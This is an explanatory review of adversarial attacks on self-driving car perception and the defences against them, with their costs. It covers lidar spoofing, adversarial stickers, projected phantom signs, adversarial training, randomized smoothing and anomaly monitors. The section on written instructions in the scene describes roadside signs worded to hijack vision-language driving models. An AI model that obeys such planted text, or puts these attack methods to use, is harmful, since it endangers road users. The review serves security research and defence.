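The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that used false lidar points to make Baidu's Apollo software detect a non-existent obstacle 2–8 metres ahead. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports reliably adding up to 200 false points to the scans of a 16-beam lidar. The back of a real car 5 metres ahead would return roughly 700 points to such a sensor, so a false car there has too few. Detectors may still accept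 it, because they also have to recognise cars that are far away or mostly hidden, which return few points too. The evidence that false points could endanger a moving car came from Baidu's simulator.

Removing a real object from lidar data is more dangerous than adding a false one, and one attack does this by exploiting the system's own filtering. Many lidars report only the strongest reflection in each direction. Software then deletes points very close to the sensor, because they usually come from the car's own body. An attacker can send a stronger pulse that replaces a real reflection with a false point in that zone. The filter deletes the false point, leaving a gap in the data where the object stands. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that this removed more than 80% of a traffic cone's points in an indoor test with the cone 2–4 metres from the sensor.

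Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes them harder to imitate. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a cruder attack that does not need to match the timing. The attacker sends pulses much faster than the lidar does, so nearly every measurement picks up false returns. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the resulting points are close to random noise, and existing countermeasures do not prevent failures such as missing a pedestrian. Software that receives only these points is unlikely to recover the scene, so the paper works from the full record of returning light, which a lidar normally reduces to a few points.

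Aiming at a small sensor on a moving car is difficult, and early studies avoided the problem by using short distances and low speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tracks the lidar and aims at it automatically. The system worked from up to 110 metres away on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. The paper reports a 96% success rate in hiding an object until the vehicle was 20 metres from it, about the distance a car needs to stop from that speed. The attack also worked on lidars with patterned pulses, if the attacker knew something about their scan timing.

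Sato and colleagues also tested a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, but only at 5 km/h on a private road at night. This is still much better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show how a robotaxi with several lidars, cameras and radars would respond.

Many vehicles also use lidar to estimate their own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shows that carefully timed false points can shift this estimate even among buildings, where earlier attacks often failed. A car with a wrong position can steer to the wrong place even if it detects every object around it correctly.

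### Objects that deceive camera and lidar together

*SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, notes that an attacker can produce misleading lidar points without a laser by placing specially shaped or ordinary objects in the scene. The 2021 survey cites an object that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from a lidar detector with an 80% success rate.

Sensor fusion should make such attacks harder, because the camera may still detect what the lidar misses. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They used a computer search to deform the surfaces of objects such as traffic cones. Changing an object's shape alters both where it reflects laser pulses and how it is shaded in a camera image, so one object can mislead both sensors. Fusion software from open-source driving systems missed the deformed objects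 in more than 90% of tests.

The group also 3D-printed its objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar, but the cars crashed into them only in a simulator. The result challenges the usual argument for fusion. A second sensor adds the most protection when it fails independently of the first, which is reasonable to expect in fog but not when someone has designed an object to defeat both.

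### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack targets only cameras. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and caused a classifier to label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The basic gradient method alters all the pixels of one picture, but a real sign looks different from every distance and angle, and an attacker cannot alter the background. The group therefore searched for a pattern that worked across many photographs, kept it within sticker-shaped areas and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

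The classifier misread the sign in every photograph taken in the lab, at distances of up to 12 metres, and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames filmed from a car moving at up to 32 km/h. These conditions favoured the attacker, because the group had built the classifier and knew its weights, filmed with a phone, and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When a program cropped the lab photographs less exactly, the classifier still misread 90% of them, and in 70% it reported the speed limit the group had chosen.

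A car has to find a sign in the whole scene before reading it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the stickers did not work on object detectors, which do both. Eykholt and colleagues accepted that their study covered only classifiers, and later extended the attack to the YOLO detector.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign reader in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its software. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that instead puts a dotted sticker on the camera itself, where it affects everything the camera records. An attacker would need to reach the car to place the sticker.

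### Signs and people made of light

An attacker can project a fake sign without touching anything on the road. For *MobilBye* (2019), researchers projected a speed limit sign from a drone as a car drove through a city. The car's Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera device that gives the driver warnings and information, reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30.

The researchers showed the device 21 unusual speed limits, such as 7, 43 and 200, and it ignored 15 of them. It reported 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It apparently matched signs to a short list of known speed limits rather than reading whatever number was shown. This usually helps when a sign is dirty or blurred, but it can also turn an impossible speed limit into a plausible one.

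Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, call such images phantoms and tested them on a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye device. On a closed road, they projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of the Tesla while its cruise control was set to 29 km/h. The car detected a person and braked to 23 km/h.

*Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reports that a phantom sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably misled the Tesla, and that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. At ten frames a second, 0.42 seconds covers about four frames, so a tracker that requires three detections in five frames would let the phantom through. A stricter rule would exclude more phantoms, but it would also exclude real signs that appear only briefly between trucks.

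*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that used a 42-inch television in place of a digital billboard. The researchers looked for the parts of the picture that viewers were least likely to notice, and added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of a campus road in response.

The camera recorded these images accurately, but the software misclassified them. A detector learns from pictures of real signs and people, and a projection has the same outline and colours. The detector does not learn to reject projections unless its training pictures include some labelled as fake. A person would also use context to recognise that a stop sign does not belong in the corner of a hamburger advertisement.

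The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have revealed that the projected pedestrian had no depth. Nassi and colleagues suggest that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and relied on the camera. This choice is defensible because radar detects people only weakly and driving software often ignores radar returns from stationary objects. Measuring depth would be less useful for detecting false signs, because real signs are also flat.

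### Production cars that remember signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on production cars. The researchers took four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling brands in the US and tried three published methods of using stickers to keep a car from detecting a sign. One was a later version of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed each pattern using two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars.

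The researchers drove each car towards the signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The researchers tried each attack three times and counted it as successful only if the car never showed the driver the sign at the point where it was needed.

| Car and sign | Attack combinations that worked | Does the car remember this sign? |
|---|---|---|
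| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three attempts. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, so they don't establish that either combination always works. The 84 failures in the other 28 combinations are stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to production cars.

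Published success rates poorly predicted how the attacks performed on the cars. The original papers reported that their attacks transferred to unfamiliar detectors in 52% of cases on average, but the average for the cars was 7%. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two that worked.

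Wang and colleagues then found that most of the cars remembered signs. They showed a parked car a sign for 1–3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign and forgot it only after passing it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attacker who wants to create a false sign needs only one success. If f₁ to fₘ are the chances of success at each of m moments, then

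chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

With five moments and the same chance at each, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |

The group applied a more detailed version of these formulas to measurements on public detectors. When the attacker knew the detector, the average success rate of the Eykholt group's method fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% over a whole approach to the sign. One of the other methods, transferred to detectors the attacker did not know, had estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one. Nobody tested false signs on the four cars, so the 64.2% figure is a prediction.

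The formulas treat each moment as independent, which is probably unrealistic because the sticker and the light stay the same throughout the approach. If an attack that works at one moment tends to work at the next, hiding a sign is easier than the formulas predict and creating one is harder. The car tests fit this pattern, since each combination worked either every time or never.

Memory also cannot explain all the results, because every attack failed on Car 1, which did not remember signs, while two attacks hid the stop sign from Car 2, which did. Wang and colleagues treat memory as one possible factor and do not settle what the others are.

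The low speed may also have made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 km/h but only about 3 seconds at 56 km/h, so it has far fewer chances to detect the sign at the higher speed. Motion blur at higher speeds could spoil the pattern on the stickers, though. The tests measured what the cars displayed to the driver, so they do not show that any car would have driven through a junction.

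### Written instructions in the scene

Driving models built on vision-language models can read text, which gives attackers a new target besides any token compression the models use. A roadside sign can work in plain view, unlike the hidden text in Trail of Bits' images. The model receives the picture and the operator's instructions as one sequence of tokens, and it learns only from training which words to treat as instructions.

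*CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) used a language model to search for wording that would change a model's decision, then put that wording on signs in the scene. With driving images, the signs produced the intended decision in up to 81.8% of cases. Signs also worked in most trials with a small robotic car. These tests used general-purpose models to choose an action, so they are weak evidence about production cars, which may have separate checks on the path they plan.

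The model may read such a sign perfectly and recognise the scene, but still choose the wrong action because it follows an instruction from someone with no authority over the car. Telling the model to ignore all text would be a poor solution, since a car has to obey notices such as the ramp-closure signs that some Waymo cars missed. A driving model needs to determine who put up a sign and whether it applies, though a convincing fake can mislead people too.

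### From experiments to public roads

Attacks that work on recorded video can be impossible to carry out on a road. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can install in their own cars. They altered the part of each video frame that showed the car ahead and measured how much openpilot's estimate of its distance changed. When the car was less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. An error that large means the car usually appeared much farther away than it was, which could delay braking.

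However, the attack calculated a new pattern for every frame and inserted it digitally. A printed sticker cannot change 20 times a second, so a real attacker would need access to the car's camera data. Someone with that access might have easier ways to cause a crash.

Even a persistent misreading may not change how a car drives, because the car may have a map that includes the stop sign, another sensor that detects the obstacle, or a driver who notices the mistake. The Tesla tests are valuable because the whole car reacted and the attackers needed no knowledge of its software. The tests show that one production car treated phantoms as real in 2020, but Tesla has since changed its vision software and dropped radar, so current models may respond differently.

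An attacker can also simply remove a stop sign, which hides it from every camera and human driver and needs no computation. A machine-specific attack becomes more attractive if it can affect many cars, spare other traffic or leave little evidence. Phantoms have some of these advantages. Nassi and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars and point out that someone could hack a digital billboard remotely. *bAdvertisement* (2022) extends the idea to printed posters by adding a false sign to an advertisement on the printing company's computers. The claim that phantoms leave no evidence is too strong, because a dashcam or the car's own cameras may record them.

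Researchers carried out all the attacks described here as experiments, which are not evidence that anyone has used such an attack to cause harm on a public road. A lack of known cases would be only mildly reassuring, because investigators could mistake a successful attack for an ordinary software fault. The deliberate interference that has become public was much simpler. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and the cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones.

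False signs and phantoms currently look like a more practical threat than stickers that hide a sign. They have worked on complete products without inside knowledge, and their effect can last after they disappear because a car can remember what it detected. They are likely to cause needless braking or a wrong speed limit, which can still lead to a crash in fast traffic. Removing a pedestrian from lidar data could do more harm, but it takes specialised equipment and skill, and a camera may still detect the person.

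## Ways to limit the damage and their costs

The right remedy depends on whether the information reached the system. If it did and the system misinterpreted it, better training may be enough. If it didn't, the system needs another sensor or a second look. When neither is available, the system can still avoid relying on its own answer. All these remedies have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, more computing time or needless stops.

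### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training attacks a network while it learns. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss J. Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst allowed change to each picture:

min over θ of E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change to the picture, ε the perturbation budget and E the average over the training pictures. A program searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. If the search takes ten steps, each training step needs about 11 times the usual computation.

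The resulting network makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The middle column of the table includes only networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

| Test and largest change per value | Accuracy lost on unaltered pictures | Average accuracy under attack |
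|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.9 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 14.0 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from published results, so differences in training data and methods may explain part of the gaps. The averages also include early work. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones.

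Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 96% of normal pictures and none of the attacked ones, while a robust network is right on 88% of normal pictures and 53% of attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer errors only when attackers alter more than 13% of the pictures. If they alter 1 in 10,000, the switch is justified only if an error on an attacked picture is at least about 1,500 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

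*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) gives two main explanations for the lost accuracy. The first is that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some kinds of data. The second, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks use faint patterns that predict labels but that an attacker can easily reverse. The explanations are compatible, because a network that stops using such patterns gives up useful information.

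Training against stronger attacks soon brings little benefit. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it raised accuracy under attack from 50.7% to 51.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.1% to 78.8%. There is also little reason to expect adversarial training to protect against kinds of change it did not include, such as stickers or projected pedestrians. Allowing too large a change to each picture during training can make a network ignore real differences, as the altered digits showed.

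### A guarantee from random noise

A network that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard form of that guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program adds different random noise to each of many copies of a picture, and an ordinary classifier labels them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.

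Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change smaller than R can then alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

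The radius is measured as an L2 norm, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture shifts each value by less than one brightness level out of 255. A shift of 8 levels in every value has a norm of about 12, and turning a 10 × 10 pixel patch from black to white gives a norm of about 17. The guarantee in this example therefore wouldn't cover stickers on a stop sign.

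On ImageNet, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, Cohen and colleagues measured these results:

| Guaranteed radius | Correct, with this guarantee | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by choosing the noise level separately for each picture, and reports good results at both small and large radii.

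The method is also slow. Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program must estimate them from samples. If 99 out of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the estimate guarantees only that p_A is at least 0.91, with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to about 0.67. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 3 kilometres. At that rate, certifying 50,000 pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor (*RRISE*, 2026).

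The program needs far fewer copies to give an answer without a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds, but the program declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification almost ten times faster, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing can still require hundreds or thousands of network runs per input.

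*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing can also issue a false guarantee, typically with a probability below 0.1%, and that even this is too high for security-critical uses. It proposes an alternative whose guarantees do not depend on chance. In practice, smoothing's small radius and lower accuracy seem more serious limits than a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee.

An answer can be guaranteed to stay the same and still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that always gives the same label would qualify for a guarantee on every picture. A picture that an attacker has already altered can qualify too, and the guarantee then applies to the wrong answer. A rotated or shifted picture is also unlikely to fall within the radius, although it still shows the same thing.

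Cullen and colleagues conclude that current guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". This warning is fair for guarantees used on the road, where nobody knows the correct label in advance, but it applies less to laboratory tests, where researchers know the labels and count only correct answers.

### One picture at several resolutions

People recognise objects from a stream of slightly different views, partly because their eyes keep moving. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, imitated this with a classifier that receives several versions of the same picture at once. For a 32 × 32 picture, the versions are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The program adds noise to each, shifts it by up to 3 pixels, slightly alters its contrast and colour, and enlarges it to the original size. An attacker's pattern then has to work at every resolution.

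The design also uses the network's earlier layers, because when an attack makes a network label a dog "car", intermediate layers often still contain mostly dog-like features. The program scores each label at many layers. For each label, it puts these scores on a common scale and takes the median or, for example, the third-highest, so that one confident but mistaken layer cannot decide the answer.

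Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The method runs the network only once, so it needs far less computation than smoothing.

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared in an independent test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the standard attacks had failed because of gradient masking. These attacks use the gradient to find a small change to the picture that causes a mistake, but the defence's random noise and its rule for combining layers made the gradient unreliable. The group averaged the gradient over many random versions of each picture. They also designed the attack on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then used it on the original network.

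| Accuracy of the public version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

In an earlier version of this test, each round of the attack mistakenly started from the picture altered by the previous round, so the changes could add up to 160 brightness levels instead of 8. Fort (2025) documented the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it before producing the results in the table. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which is better than 13.6% but still far below the original 48%.

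Fort also argues that some successful attacks changed what the picture appears to show. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of labels, most people chose "road", as the network had. Zhang and colleagues agree that people can recognise some of these changes, but found others that people could not.

Several versions of one picture all contain the attacker's changes, so the attacker can design a pattern that works on all of them. The token-selection defence based on shifted views lost most of its benefit against this kind of attack.

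### When two sensors fail together

A second sensor can supply information that the first never received. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. If a share c of each sensor's failures has a common cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is

c p + [(1 − c) p]²

where p is the failure rate of each sensor.

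| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors miss the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

If common causes account for 10% of each sensor's failures, joint failures are about 100 times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently. Such causes include mud on all the sensors, a fault in their power supply and an attacker who designs an object to defeat several sensors at once. Adding a third sensor would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% would make joint failures about nine times rarer.

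The calculation also assumes that the car responds when either sensor detects an obstacle. That rule increases false alarms. If each sensor falsely detects an obstacle in one case in 1,000 and these errors are independent, the car responds to a false detection in about one case in 500.

A network that fuses sensor data may not follow such a rule at all. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two simulated driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, by disturbing only their cameras. One disturbance imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by affecting a camera's image stabiliser. When it affected every frame, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5, although every other sensor still worked normally. (The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.)

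The test used a single route of 1,130 metres, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher with a disturbance than without one, so small differences mean little, but falls this large are harder to dismiss. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, likewise warns that sensor fusion can amplify an error in perception. Hiding each sensor at random during training could teach the network to drive without it, but may lower the network's performance when all the sensors work.

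### Looking again and declining to answer

A car can also get new information from the sensors it already has. It can slow down, wait for the next frame or process a distant region at full resolution. Full resolution would make the pedestrian at 100 metres 31 pixels tall instead of 10. If each frame had a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in three frames would be 0.1%. Successive frames are rarely independent, because glare or a parked van can hide the same person in all of them. The car also keeps moving while it waits for more frames.

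If another look does not help, a system can abstain, which means declining to give an answer. Suppose a sign classifier's results on 10,000 signs depend on its confidence as follows:

| Confidence | Signs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 7,000 | 7 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 60 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 800 | 160 |
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Raising the confidence required for an answer lowers both coverage and the error rate. The last two columns give the total penalty if each abstention counts as 1 and each error counts as either 10 or 100.

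| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Errors among answers | Total cost, error = 10 | Total cost, error = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.3% | 3,270 | 32,700 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 2.3% | 2,470 | 22,900 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.7% | 1,670 | 7,700 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.1% | 3,070 | 3,700 |

The system should abstain whenever the chance of an error is greater than the harm of abstaining divided by the harm of an error. If an error is 10 times as harmful as abstaining, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9. If an error is 100 times as harmful, the minimum should be 0.99, and the system will leave 30% of the signs unanswered.

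A minimum-confidence rule works only if confidence falls when errors become more likely. The simple classifier that had learned colour instead of shape labelled a red square "disc" with 98.2% confidence, so a 90% minimum would not have caught the mistake. Cohen and colleagues also note that an attacker could make the smoothed classifier abstain by altering a picture just enough to split its vote.

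A moving car cannot do nothing, so abstaining has to trigger a cautious action such as slowing down. Interfuser includes a safety controller that does something similar, and this probably helped it in several tests. When Sahu and colleagues added ghost objects to every frame using the larger of two perturbation budgets, Interfuser scored 50 and Transfuser scored 5. But without an attack, Interfuser drove so slowly, with so many unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

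### Detecting unfamiliar and altered inputs

A separate program called an anomaly detector can check for unusual inputs, instead of relying on the classifier's confidence. It learns how ordinary inputs vary and flags those outside that range. It needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle catch new ones. Sahu and colleagues applied a standard anomaly detection method to their camera images. It at least partly separated blurred pictures from normal ones, but it did not separate pictures with ghost objects or electromagnetic interference.

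The group's own detector learns from examples of all three attacks. It reduces each image to 64 numbers, then compares the views from three overlapping cameras and from two successive frames a twentieth of a second apart. A real car should appear consistently in the overlapping views and should not vanish between frames. The check takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so it would add almost no delay.

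In a limited test, the detector classified all 4,450 samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. The routes were new, but the attacks were of the same three types and came from the same simulator, and the attackers did not know about the detector. Finding no false alarms in 1,780 samples is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 0.17%, which would mean about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 checks a second. A car that stopped for each one would be unusable, so a practical system would have to require several alarms in a row or respond more gently.

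### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A system with a fixed list of object types has trouble when something fits none of them or when its classification keeps changing, as it did for the woman with the bicycle in Tempe. Occupancy prediction doesn't require classifying objects. A network divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. Some versions also estimate how the contents are moving. Tesla presented a system of this kind in 2022.

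A grid of 40-centimetre cubes that covers 80 × 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres has 640,000 cubes. At one bit per cube, it takes about 100 times as much data as the object list in the earlier example. Halving the width of the cubes would multiply their number by eight. The grid still discards far more than it keeps, but the planner can avoid an overturned trailer or a fallen tree even if the network has no category for it.

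Some errors would remain even with a grid. An occupied cube may contain a concrete block or a plastic bag, so a car that avoids every occupied cube will sometimes brake needlessly. To predict whether a person will step off the kerb, the software still has to recognise that the cubes contain a person. Waymo's software had detected the utility pole that its car hit in Phoenix but had given it a low damage score, which a grid would not have corrected. A flooded road could appear in the grid as a flat, empty surface.

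Training can also teach an occupancy network to overlook small obstacles. Developers often derive the correct answers for training from lidar scans, so a chain or a pane of glass that the lidar misses may be labeled as empty space. If every cube has equal weight in the training loss, a standing person who fills four cubes has very little effect on the loss.

### Training for rare and costly errors

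Cost-weighted training gives some errors more influence than others. It multiplies the loss for each training example by a weight:

loss = −Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and wᵢ is the weight for that example. Suppose the true probability that a stopped vehicle is a school bus is 1%. If every bus example has a weight of 100 and every other example a weight of 1, the best answer for the network to learn is

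100 × 0.01 / (100 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 50%

Giving the examples of buses more weight in training makes the network treat a small chance of a bus as an even chance. Engineers could get a similar result by lowering the threshold for "bus" after training, but by then the network may have lost the features that distinguish a bus from a truck. Weighting the examples makes it more likely to keep those features. It also leads to more false alarms, and if there are only a few examples, the network may memorise those pictures.

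The same idea applies to guarantees. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adapts smoothing to errors that differ in severity. Suppose noisy copies of a stop sign get the label "stop" 90% of the time, "give way" 9% and "speed limit" 1%, with σ at 0.5. The standard radius, which compares "stop" with the runner-up, "give way", is 0.66. If only "speed limit" would be dangerous, "stop" can be compared with that label alone, which guarantees that no change smaller than 0.90 will produce "speed limit".

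Giving an event more weight in training doesn't help if the training data contain no example of it. To find 300 examples of an event that occurs in one frame in a million, people would have to look through about 300 million random frames. If a search program could detect 90% of such events and wrongly flagged one ordinary frame in 1,000, it would have to scan about 333 million frames, but people would need to check only about 333,000 of them.

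Targeted collection can make it practical to train a network on rare scenes, but the program that searches for those scenes may miss the same unusual buses as the network. Driving reports of a sudden stop or a passenger's complaint may lead engineers to scenes nobody had thought to look for. Waymo's repeated work-zone incidents suggest that correcting the known cases may still leave many similar ones unsolved.

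### Blind spots in the monitors

Every detector and warning system, including Tesla's check for degraded cameras, also reduces its input. Some different inputs must therefore produce the same result, and the system may have blind spots of its own. In the detector that Sahu and colleagues built, for example, many different pictures must produce the same 64 numbers. A second monitor added to check the first would have the same problem.

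The objection is correct, so no chain of monitors can be guaranteed to catch every error. But a monitor only has to check one thing, such as whether the camera image is reliable, and a representation can be sufficient for that while losing nearly everything else about the scene. The monitor can also have blind spots, as long as they differ from those of the system it checks.

Suppose a driving system misreads one scene in 1,000 and its monitor misses 20% of those errors. Uncaught errors then occur in one scene in 5,000, a fifth as many as without the monitor. The 20% has to be measured on scenes that the driving system misreads, because a monitor that performs well on average may fail on those.

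A monitor that uses the features of the network it checks cannot distinguish inputs that the network maps to the same features. A monitor that receives the original pixels can avoid this problem, but it still cannot detect anything the camera failed to record, such as an LED pulse between two exposures.

A monitor that faces deliberate attacks must also resist them, which brings back the trade-off of adversarial training. *FrameShield* (2025), which detects unusual events in video, became less accurate on unaltered video when its developers trained it against attacks. A different training objective, designed to balance accuracy and protection, recovered a little of that accuracy but noticeably weakened the protection.
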